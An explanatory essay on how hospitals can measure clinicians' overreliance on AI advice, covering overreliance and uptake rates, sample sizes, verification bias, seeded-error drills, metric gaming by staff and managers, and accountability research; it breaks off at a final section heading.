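Suppose an AI tool labels scans as cancer or no cancer, and two clinicians each read 1,000 scans, recording an initial judgement before they see the label. Each clinician's initial judgement is right on 70 of the 100 scans the AI gets wrong, and wrong on 180 of the 900 it gets right. Both clinicians keep a judgement that matches the AI's label, and they differ only in when they switch to the label if it doesn't match.

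| Initial judgement | AI output | Final decision | What happened | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted a correction | 144 | 116 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected correct advice | 36 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice | 49 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Abandoned a right answer | 21 | 49 |
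| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared error | 30 | 30 |

The overreliance rate is how often the clinician switched to the AI's answer in the 70 cases where the AI was wrong and the initial judgement was right. The corresponding rate for correct advice, which can be called the uptake rate, is how often the clinician switched in the 180 cases where the AI was right and the initial judgement was wrong.

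| Measure | Calculation | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI ÷ all cases | 915 ÷ 1,000 = 91.5% | 915 ÷ 1,000 = 91.5% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 165 ÷ 250 = 66% | 165 ÷ 250 = 66% |
| Overreliance rate | Right answers abandoned ÷ cases with AI wrong and initial judgement right | 21 ÷ 70 = 30% | 49 ÷ 70 = 70% |
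| Uptake rate | Corrections accepted ÷ cases with AI right and initial judgement wrong | 144 ÷ 180 = 80% | 116 ÷ 180 = 64% |
| Final accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all cases | 913 ÷ 1,000 = 91.3% | 857 ÷ 1,000 = 85.7% |

The agreement rate does not distinguish these clinicians, yet B makes 56 more errors per thousand scans. B's patients would have done better if B had accepted every AI answer, since the AI alone is right 90% of the time. Comparing accuracy with and without the tool would not have revealed the problem either, because both clinicians were 79% accurate without it and both improved with it.

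*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for the switch fraction, which looks more promising because it leaves out cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, but it is also 66% for both. Switching is often right. In Goh, Bunning and colleagues' *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 US physicians answered four questions about a patient with chest pain, then saw or asked for GPT-4's advice and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who watched a white male actor play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who watched a Black female actor. A hospital that counted every changed answer as overreliance would have counted these improvements as overreliance too, although one case is weak evidence of how often that happens.

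*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. A and B follow the AI equally often when they disagree with it, so the whole gap between them is of the second kind. B follows wrong advice (70%) slightly more often than right advice (64%). A doctor who chose at random in each disagreement, following the AI 66% of the time, would average 86.3%, a little better than B. Telling B to trust the AI less would therefore be poor advice, because B needs a better way of recognising the AI's mistakes.

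### Why the initial judgement has to be in the calculation

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring reliance with two such rates. They call the uptake rate relative AI reliance. The other, relative self-reliance, is the share of cases in which people keep a right answer despite wrong advice, so in a task with two possible answers it equals 100% minus the overreliance rate.

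Many earlier studies used a simpler measure, the share of AI errors that end up in the final decision. That share is 51% for A and 79% for B. Both figures include the 30 scans that the clinician had already misread before seeing the AI's label. Schemmer and colleagues object that this combines two ethically different situations, one in which a person gave up the right answer because of the AI and one in which the person could not have solved the case anyway. The simpler measure would also make a skilled clinician look less overreliant than a weaker one who defers to the AI just as readily.

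The overreliance rate excludes the 30 shared errors, even though the AI may have reassured the clinician and prevented a second look that would have caught the mistake. No calculation on these four items can detect this effect, because the record would look the same if the AI had made no difference. A hospital should count shared errors separately.

Both rates need reporting, because a single change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants accepted correct advice more often with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones. However, participants given example-based explanations were worse at rejecting wrong advice than those given no explanation. A hospital that tracked only the uptake of correct advice would have judged the example-based explanations a success.

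The overreliance rate has no natural target. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI is more accurate than the person on average, and its errors follow no pattern the person could detect, the best policy is to follow it every time, which gives an overreliance rate of 100%. A high rate is therefore a sign of bad practice only if the clinician could have spotted the errors. The two rates also treat all errors as equal, but in cancer screening a missed tumour usually matters more than a needless recall. It therefore makes sense to calculate the overreliance rate separately for findings the AI missed and for false alarms.

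Real decisions often have more than two possible answers. A doctor who suspects asthma may switch to pneumonia after the AI suggests it, when the patient has heart failure. Neither rate counts this change from one error to another. Reliance is even harder to measure in treatment choices. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) laid out the options for sepsis on a grid of fluid volume and doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Participants sometimes chose a plan next to the one the AI had mentioned. They did so selectively, depending on the quality of the advice, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions. A measure that checks only whether the final plan matched the AI's would record these choices simply as rejections.

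For estimates on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moved toward the AI's answer divided by how far apart the two were at first. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees the AI say 80% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Like the switch fraction, it does not measure whether the change was wise.

### Dermatologists who seldom switched

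Most of the evidence behind these measures comes from studies of people outside medicine. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers. A relevant exception is *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), an online experiment with 223 dermatologists, most recruited through the German professional association.

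Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers made the AI's rating wrong on five randomly chosen images and told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate. The study recorded 5,352 decisions, with all the data needed to calculate the two rates.

The dermatologists changed a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 82 of 569 cases, an overreliance rate of 14.4%. They changed a wrong judgement to follow correct advice in 139 of 1,384 cases, an uptake rate of 10.0%. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had accepted every AI answer. They rejected correct advice 1,245 times, roughly 15 times as often as they gave up a correct answer. A hospital that looked only for overreliance would have missed this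 larger problem.

On these figures the dermatologists, like clinician B, were slightly more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but part of that comes from the scoring. Küper and colleagues treated any answer from 41 to 60, the middle of the slider, as incorrect. This inflates the overreliance rate, because a dermatologist who rated a benign lesion at 35 and moved to 45 after wrong advice was counted as giving up a right answer. It also lowers the uptake rate, because one who rated a malignant lesion at 30 and moved to 55 after correct advice was not counted as accepting the correction. Measured by weight of advice, the same dermatologists leaned slightly more towards correct advice than towards wrong advice. A hospital that records probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers will also have to decide how to score the middle of the scale, and should check whether its conclusions hold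 under a different scoring rule.

### How many cases it takes

Only cases in which the AI was wrong and the initial judgement right contribute to the overreliance rate, and a good tool produces few of them. The usual formula for estimating a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a rate of 30% and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.01, or about 81 informative cases. In the worked example, 7% of all cases are informative, so the hospital needs about 1,160 cases with known truth to say that the rate lies roughly between 20% and 40%. Halving the margin to five points takes about 4,600 cases. If the AI were wrong on one scan in a hundred instead of one in ten, the original margin would take about 11,600 cases, so it is harder to find out whether clinicians still check a more accurate tool.

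Few individual clinicians will ever reach such numbers. A doctor with 200 usable cases a year has about 14 informative ones. If the doctor abandoned a right answer in four of them, the estimated rate is 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 58%. Among doctors whose true rate is 30%, about one in eleven would show a rate of 50% or more over 14 cases by chance. In a department of 20 such doctors, about two would look far worse than their colleagues even though their true rate is the same.

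A league table of individual overreliance rates would therefore be mostly noise, and using one to discipline or reward doctors would be unfair. Very large differences are detectable. For an 80% chance of telling apart A and B, whose rates differ by 40 points, reviewers need about 24 informative cases from each, or roughly 340 cases per clinician in total. A single switch may also be worth discussing with a colleague as a case to learn from, but not as a measurement of the doctor.

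Pooling cases across doctors gives a more precise estimate. If the 20 doctors in the department contribute 200 cases each, the hospital has 280 informative cases and can estimate the department's rate to within about five points. The true margin is somewhat wider, because cases from the same doctor resemble each other. The average can also hide differences between doctors, since a department at 50% may consist of ten doctors like A and ten like B. It is often more useful to divide pooled data by things the hospital can change, such as night shifts, the type of scan or the version of the model.

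### Watching for change

A hospital may care less about the exact rate than about whether it is rising, for instance after a software update or a cut in staffing. A control chart, a standard tool for detecting such changes, plots each month's rate around a centre line that marks the long-run average. Limits above and below the line, usually three standard errors away, mark the range that chance alone would seldom exceed. Staff investigate only when a point falls outside the limits, which protects clinicians from being called to account for ordinary monthly variation.

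Suppose a hospital group has an average overreliance rate of 30% and collects 40 informative cases a month, which requires about 570 cases with known truth. The standard error is 7.2 points, so the limits are about 8% and 52%. A jump to 70% would almost certainly show up in the first month. After a rise to 45%, the monthly rate would cross the upper limit only about one month in five, so detection would take nearly five months on average. Additional rules, such as treating eight months in a row above the centre line as a signal, shorten the wait, as does a cumulative chart, which adds up small excesses from month to month. Both cause more false alarms unless the group adjusts the limits.

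Case mix can also produce a false signal. If the AI's mistakes become subtler, more clinicians will follow them even though their habits have not changed. Someone still has to read the cases to find out why the chart changed.

### When nobody knows who was right

The calculations so far assume that the hospital can find out when the AI was wrong. For many cases it cannot, and those cases are not a random sample. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, list partial verification among the weaknesses of research on AI for thyroid lumps. Doctors send suspicious lumps for biopsy or surgery and leave the rest alone, so the record contains confirmed diagnoses mainly for the suspicious ones.

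This can keep overreliance out of the record. Suppose all 70 informative cases in the worked example are cancers that the AI labelled harmless. In 21 of them, clinician B resists the AI and orders a biopsy, which confirms the cancer. In the other 49, B accepts the AI's answer and orders nothing. If only ten of those 49 cancers are discovered during the follow-up period, the hospital will calculate B's overreliance rate as 10 out of 31, or 32%, which makes B look like A.

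A biopsy does not always give a clear answer either. According to Li and Wang, 15% to 30% of thyroid cell samples give an indeterminate result. They add that a model trained to recognise cancer under the microscope may find cancers that would never have harmed the patient. A doctor who overruled such a model would count as underreliant but may have spared the patient an operation. Another problem is incorporation bias, in which the AI output influences the diagnosis later used to score it. If a hospital scores the AI against discharge summaries that contain the doctor's final diagnosis, each AI error the doctor accepted will count as a correct answer.

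The remedy is to establish the correct answer for a random sample of cases, whatever the clinician decided, by follow-up after a fixed time or by an expert panel that does not see the AI output. Recording initial judgements greatly reduces the work. In a task with two possible answers, both rates depend only on cases in which the initial judgement and the AI disagreed, which is a quarter of the cases in the example. A panel that spends five minutes on each case would need 97 hours for all 1,160, but about 24 hours for the 290 disagreements. It should still review some of the cases in which the two agreed, because it would otherwise miss errors they shared. The eventual diagnosis is the right standard for judging the tool, but the panel should judge the clinician on the information available at the time.

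### Signs of overreliance in AI drafts

Some clinical AI doesn't give an answer that a clinician can match or reject. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement rates and switch fractions fail for language models. A doctor may keep half of a drafted letter, or reach a diagnosis over several rounds of questions with no clear moment of decision. They suggest measuring how much the final text differs from the draft, tracking whether users open the sources, and planting errors to see who finds them.

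Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 practising primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers recorded the doctors' edits and had planted serious errors in four drafts: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. One doctor caught all four errors. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

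The study had only 20 participants, no real patients and errors in more than a fifth of the drafts. It also had no comparison with replies that doctors wrote themselves, which can contain mistakes too. Still, the participants were practising clinicians doing a task that more than 100 US health systems already give to AI, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a doctor's signature guarantees that the draft was checked.

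The figures also show that edits are a weak sign of checking. If at least 65% of doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, then at least a fifth changed something in the draft and left the error in place. Many edits have nothing to do with accuracy. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors, in which AI drafts often ran too long or skipped follow-up questions. A doctor who trims a wordy draft may not have checked its medical content. A doctor may also read a draft carefully, find it correct and send it unedited.

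Editing time is just as ambiguous. In simulations cited in *For the record*, a review of voice technology that drafts clinical notes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. A doctor who signs a long note after ten seconds has almost certainly not read it. Above such a minimum, the time is little help in judging how well the doctor checked the note. The review adds that omissions are particularly difficult to catch, because the reader has to notice what is absent. Managers may even see shorter editing times as an improvement. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments, treats fewer typed characters and earlier completion of notes as signs that the work had become less taxing, but cautions that the work may have shifted from writing to verification. Less typing could also mean that doctors have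 stopped correcting the drafts.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tested such signs against planted errors, though not with clinicians. They logged clicks, scrolling and typing by 77 participants from two universities, who ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot that gave them false information. When planning the trip, those who kept more of the false information tended to paste whole paragraphs without editing, five or six times a minute. Reading through the task at the start occurred only in groups with low or average overreliance. But a small group typically paused for a long time before asking the chatbot about the survival equipment, then accepted its answer, so slowness does not prove that a user is scrutinising the chatbot's answers.

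For diagnostic tools, the best of these signs is probably whether the clinician opened the source data, because doing so is part of checking the AI's output. It misses clinicians who looked at the data and deferred to the AI anyway. A hospital should not assume that any of these signs works in its own clinics. It can test them on cases where the correct answer is known, by measuring whether doctors who accept drafts quickly or leave sources unopened miss more errors.

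### Seeded cases and reliance drills

A seeded case is a test case with a known AI error, inserted to see whether the clinician catches it. Because the hospital chose the error, it already knows the AI is wrong. It can also create informative cases whenever it needs them. If clinicians' initial judgement is right in 70% of seeded cases, as in the worked example, 116 seeded cases yield the 81 informative cases needed for a margin of error of ten percentage points.

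Keeping the test realistic limits the saving. With one seeded error in ten cases, clinicians still have to read about 1,160 cases. With one in two, they read only 232, but they will soon notice that the AI is wrong half the time and become more suspicious than they would be at work. The seeded errors also have to resemble those the tool really makes, because absurd errors will make clinicians look vigilant and exceptionally subtle ones will make them look careless. The best source is the hospital's own log of real errors.

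Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose running such tests during ordinary work. They compare their reliance drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. In their medical example, a language model drafts doctors' emails to patients and, perhaps once in a thousand drafts, inserts a small but important medical error. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the system blocks it and points out the error. Doctors can suspend the drills when a message is urgent. Someone who keeps failing might take a course on checking AI output, and if many staff fail, the hospital might restructure the work or remove the tool.

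If one draft in a thousand is a drill, 81 drills require 81,000 emails. A large hospital group could collect that many, but a single doctor might see only one or two drills a year. Drills at this rate can therefore measure overreliance across an organisation, but for an individual doctor they are at most a reminder. The doctor also makes no initial judgement before the AI drafts an email, so a failed drill shows only that the doctor missed the error. It doesn't show that the doctor would have written the reply correctly unaided, though that is often a fair assumption.

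Hunter and colleagues outline a trial but report no results. In the trial, about 150 medical students would be divided into three groups. One group would answer questions without AI, another with it, and a third with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. If the third group scored worse overall than the second, the drills would have replaced overreliance with underreliance. Until someone runs such a trial, it is unknown whether drills improve checking.

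The ethical objection to seeding errors into live work is that the hospital deliberately gives its doctors false medical information about real patients. The block on sending might fail, or a doctor might act on the error in another way, such as by telling the patient over the phone. Even a drill that goes to plan takes attention that another patient may need. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could make staff anxious about being tricked, turn them against good advice or lead them to use AI systems that nobody monitors. They recommend a risk assessment beforehand and a debriefing afterwards, and they accept that in some settings the risk is always too high for live drills.

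One argument for seeding is that the AI already makes errors that no one planted, with no block to stop them and no debriefing afterwards. Doctors can't learn how often they miss errors unless they are tested on known ones. This argument has some force, but it supports testing in general more than deception on the ward. A hospital can get most of the benefit by mixing seeded errors into past cases that clinicians read in a separate session. For patient messages, *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes the case for an isolated test environment outside the live health record. However, people who know they are being tested check more carefully, so the result is closer to the minimum overreliance to expect than to the usual amount.

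If a hospital plants errors in live work, it should tell staff in advance that it will do so, but not when. It should limit them to decisions that are slow and reversible, which rules out treatment advice in an emergency department. It should also remove every planted error from the record straight away and agree with staff on who may see individual results.

### How the rates can be gamed

Any of these measures can become misleading once something depends on it, even if a hospital only shows clinicians their scores. The simplest way for a clinician to get an overreliance rate of zero is never to switch to the AI's answer. In the worked example, a clinician who did this would stay at their initial accuracy of 79%, missing 180 corrections to avoid 70 possible mistakes. Reporting the uptake rate alongside the overreliance rate would reveal this, because the uptake rate would also be zero.

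A careless or deliberately wrong initial judgement is more difficult to detect, and it makes both rates look better. If the AI is also wrong, the case drops out of the overreliance rate, since there was no right answer to abandon. If the AI is right, switching to its answer counts as accepting a correction. A clinician who enters "no cancer" every time without looking, and then reads the scan properly with the AI's label in view, could end up with excellent figures. The hospital should therefore also track the accuracy of each clinician's initial judgements and compare it with their accuracy on days without AI. A sudden fall would suggest that the clinician has stopped taking the initial judgement seriously or has lost some skill, though the hospital could not tell which from the figures alone.

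Managers and vendors can also manipulate the figures. They can seed obvious errors, leave disputed cases out of the truth panel's sample, or report the agreement rate as evidence that doctors are satisfied with the tool. Setting the sampling rule, the source of seeded errors and the scoring method before anyone sees the data makes this harder, as does having someone outside the department that bought the tool do the counting.

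## How expecting to answer for a decision changes checking

An audit log or error rate can change how clinicians check AI output only if they expect someone to look at the log or rate. Psychologists call this accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone else. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgement.

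Almost all the evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias comes from students, pilots and online participants. One small experiment with radiologists comes close to testing the effect of logging, and its result is discouraging.

### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide, when they must explain how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out, and when they do not know what their audience thinks. In the interview, Tetlock added that people must respect the audience and not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done.

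The reasoning behind these conditions is that people want approval and prefer to get it with little effort. They can say what the audience wants to hear, if they know what that is, or defend a position they have already taken. When they can do neither, they have to imagine what a critic might object to, and that leads them to evidence they would otherwise have skipped.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this by asking 325 participants for their views on four political issues, such as the death penalty. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their views in a taped conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after taking a position. Two coders then scored the complexity of these thoughts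 from 1 (a single point of view) to 7 (several points of view, with the connections between them worked out).

| Person the participant expected to answer to | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

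Expecting to answer to a stranger with unknown views produced the most complex thinking, but only in people who had not yet taken a position. Among people who had already taken one, the members of every group that expected to answer to someone had started to collect reasons why they were right, and they thought more simply than the group that expected to answer to no one.

Participants also shifted their answers toward the views of the person they expected to answer to. On a scale from 1 to 7, with higher scores more liberal, they averaged 4.80 when their answers were anonymous, 5.49 when they expected to answer to a liberal, and 4.37 when they expected to answer to a conservative. This shift appeared only in people who wrote down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to be automatic, but concluded that participants had used the time to imagine the other person's point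 of view.

These scores measure how complex the thinking was, not whether it was correct, and political questions have no set of correct answers to score against. A doctor can weigh many considerations and still get the diagnosis wrong.

### A doctor whose log somebody will read

In the earlier example, a doctor enters "heart failure" for a breathless patient, sees the AI suggest pneumonia and switches to that diagnosis without opening the blood test. Knowing that a reviewer reads a sample of the logs might have helped, depending on the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock describe.

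A log that is always running doesn't by itself satisfy the timing condition, because the doctor has to expect the review while making the decision. The doctor is unlikely to be thinking about a sentence in a staff handbook at 14:07, and a reminder on the screen would come closer to what the experiments tested. If the doctor first hears of the review three weeks later, when somebody asks why the diagnosis was pneumonia, they will probably look for reasons why pneumonia was sensible, including the AI's 81%.

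A hospital needs a record of doctors' initial judgements to count how often they abandon right answers, and forming a view first seems to reduce deference to the AI. But entering a diagnosis in a log that a colleague will read also commits the doctor to it. The doctor may then defend the diagnosis against the AI's advice, even when the diagnosis is wrong and the AI is right. Logging initial judgements could therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance. In the 1989 experiment, taking a position did not simplify the thinking of people who expected to answer to nobody. Promising doctors that reviewers will not hold a wrong first answer against them might therefore help, though this is untested.

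Outcome accountability means being judged only on how a decision turned out. If an AI tool is right nine times in ten and the doctor finds it hard to tell which answers are wrong, the safest course under outcome accountability is to accept them all. When one turns out badly, the doctor can say that the software is usually right. Process accountability means having to justify how one reached the decision. This encourages checking, because a doctor who hasn't looked at a blood test result will struggle to explain why it did not change the diagnosis. It also suits diagnoses that nobody can confirm for months.

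However, process accountability is not always better. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a study of forecasters, found that process accountability led them to share knowledge more effectively, but that forecasters who answered for both process and results were more accurate than those who answered for process alone. A hospital that reviews procedure should therefore also compare doctors' decisions with the eventual diagnosis where one exists.

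The audience may be the hardest condition to meet. If the reviewer led the purchase of the AI tool, or the department circulates a list of the doctors who override it most often, doctors will expect to have to explain themselves only if they reject the AI's answer. Agreeing with the software is then the easiest way to have a defensible record. In that department, announcing that somebody reads the logs could increase the overreliance that the logs are supposed to catch. A reviewer known to despise the tool could have the opposite effect, leading doctors to reject correct advice.

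Research on managers suggests this worry is realistic. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that managers who must report to others may consider how much those people will value an algorithm's advice, and that anticipating a third party's preferences can worsen decisions. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability sometimes led real advertising agency staff to emphasise information their key constituencies would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

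Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people at work usually know who will judge them. In a department of 20 doctors, everyone knows who likes the new software. A hospital could make the reviewer and their views harder to predict by choosing the reviewer at random after the decision, perhaps from another site, and by asking the same questions whether the doctor accepted or rejected the AI's answer. It also has to decide whether the reviewer should be an equal or a superior, and collaborative or adversarial. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) discuss the same choices for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*.

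### Students in a simulated cockpit

Much of the experimental work on automation bias comes from aviation. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a computer task that imitates part of a pilot's job. Participants used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka told participants that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

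In the first experiment, 80 students did the task with or without the aid. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Over all 100 events, students still did better with the aid (89 correct responses against 84).

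Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is one reason to think accountability might help, since it reminds people that they are still responsible. But the correlation could also arise because students who had stopped checking said afterwards that checking was the aid's job.

Skitka then tested several remedies that did not involve having to answer to anyone, using 144 students. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The training told some students that they could check the instructions, told others that they must, and taught the rest that people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids and how to avoid both.

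| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Omission errors, average over all students | 1.85 of 6 |
| Commission errors, average over all students | 3.25 of 6 |
| Commission errors after training that students could check | 3.84 of 6 |
| Commission errors after training that students must check | 3.31 of 6 |
| Commission errors after training about the two kinds of error | 2.59 of 6 |
| Effect of a second crew member | None detected |
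| Effect of the "Verify" prompt | None detected |

Only the training about errors made a detectable difference, and it did not reduce omission errors. These results should concern hospitals, because a line under an AI output telling the doctor to verify it is much like Skitka's prompt. No one asked the students who had to verify whether they had done so. The second crew member did not take the place of an audience either, since that student shared responsibility for monitoring and also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to work through. When two colleagues are equally busy and equally responsible, each may leave the checking to the other.

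Another of Skitka's experiments helps explain why people obeyed wrong instructions. Seventy students read about an emergency in which a flight computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. They knew how reliable each source was, and on average they followed the more reliable one, with no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check the gauges rather than from reading and discounting them. If the same is true of doctors, asking them to account for what they checked addresses the right problem. But doctors rarely have reliability figures for both the AI and the evidence against it, so more of them may look at the evidence and still defer to the AI.

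In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, summarizing the research, credits accountability with reducing both omission and commission errors.

These participants answered for results, but in this kind of simulator that is nearly the same as answering for process, so the finding need not conflict with the view that process accountability works better. The gauges are always right, so anyone who wants to be accurate only has to look at them. In medicine, a doctor can check everything and still be wrong, or be right without checking. Rewarding doctors for accuracy will therefore not necessarily increase checking, and holding them to account for the number of patients they see per hour may reduce it.

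Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Both aids erred far more often than clinical software should, so the result is weak evidence about a tool that is seldom wrong.

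In these experiments the researcher was usually in the room, unlike the reader of a hospital log. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared with the partner, but not significantly in how ready they said they were to justify their decisions, so it is hard to say what caused the differences. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. A hospital log runs for years, much longer than an afternoon's experiment, and clinicians may forget about it if no one ever asks them a question.

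### Why pilots did not respond

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues studied professional pilots as well as students. In *Automation bias* (1998), pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots answer for their performance did not significantly change it.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly, and they made fewer errors. The researchers did not assign this feeling of accountability, so the association cannot show that making another pilot feel accountable would lead to more checking, or that hospitals should cultivate the feeling. Conscientious pilots may both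 feel accountable and check their instruments, and pilots who had checked may have found it easier to describe themselves as accountable.

Assigned accountability worked on students but not on pilots, most plausibly because professional pilots already answer to their airline, their regulator and the colleague in the next seat, so an experimenter's request adds little. A student in a laboratory starts with almost no accountability, so the same request is a large change. Pilots have also spent years with automation that nearly always works, and a single instruction may not change a habit formed over that time. It is also possible that the request did affect the pilots, since a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that there was no effect.

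Accountability has had limited effects in other professions too. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes a study of auditors and salespeople, who distorted new information to favour whichever option was already in the lead. Accountability reduced the distortion somewhat in the salespeople and not at all in the auditors. An early AI suggestion could likewise become the leading option, and a doctor might then read an ambiguous test result as support for it.

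Experienced clinicians resemble the pilots more than the students, because they hold licences, patients can sue them, and colleagues read their notes. A general announcement that the hospital logs AI use will therefore probably do little to change how they check. A review is more likely to change it if it covers something nobody asked about before, such as which evidence the doctor opened before accepting the AI's answer. Trainees may respond more strongly than their seniors, but no one has compared them.

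### Payment and immediate feedback

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In its experiments, people solved reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is often wrong. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles incorrectly.

The third experiment had 450 online participants. One group received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right. The other group received no bonuses or feedback.

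| Measure | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's right answer after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved puzzles for which the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved puzzles for which the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved a puzzle without access to the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

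The first two rows are encouraging because participants rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. If they had simply become more suspicious, both figures in the right-answer rows would have fallen. The last row makes the result less impressive, because participants given bonuses and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles on their own but only 45.5% when a faulty chatbot was available. That gap of 18.7 percentage points compares with 11.7 points without bonuses and feedback. People tried harder and reasoned better, but they still did much worse with the faulty chatbot than alone. The unaided figures come from one puzzle per person, so the change in the gap is uncertain.

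Shaw and Nave combined the bonus with the feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. Feedback may explain much of the combined effect, since it showed participants within seconds that the chatbot had been wrong, while a doctor may wait weeks to learn of an AI's error. Participants also didn't have to explain themselves to anyone, so the experiment tests incentives more than accountability.

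Participants were also more confident with the chatbot available (82.2% against 77.5%), and about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. A hospital that tells doctors to check the AI whenever they feel unsure will therefore miss many cases where the AI is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect in its title occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. In medicine, admitting uncertainty often leads to another test.

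Doctors also need time to check, however motivated they are. One who expects questions about an unopened blood test still needs a moment to open it. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% when the chatbot was available.

### Radiologists who thought the AI result would stay on file

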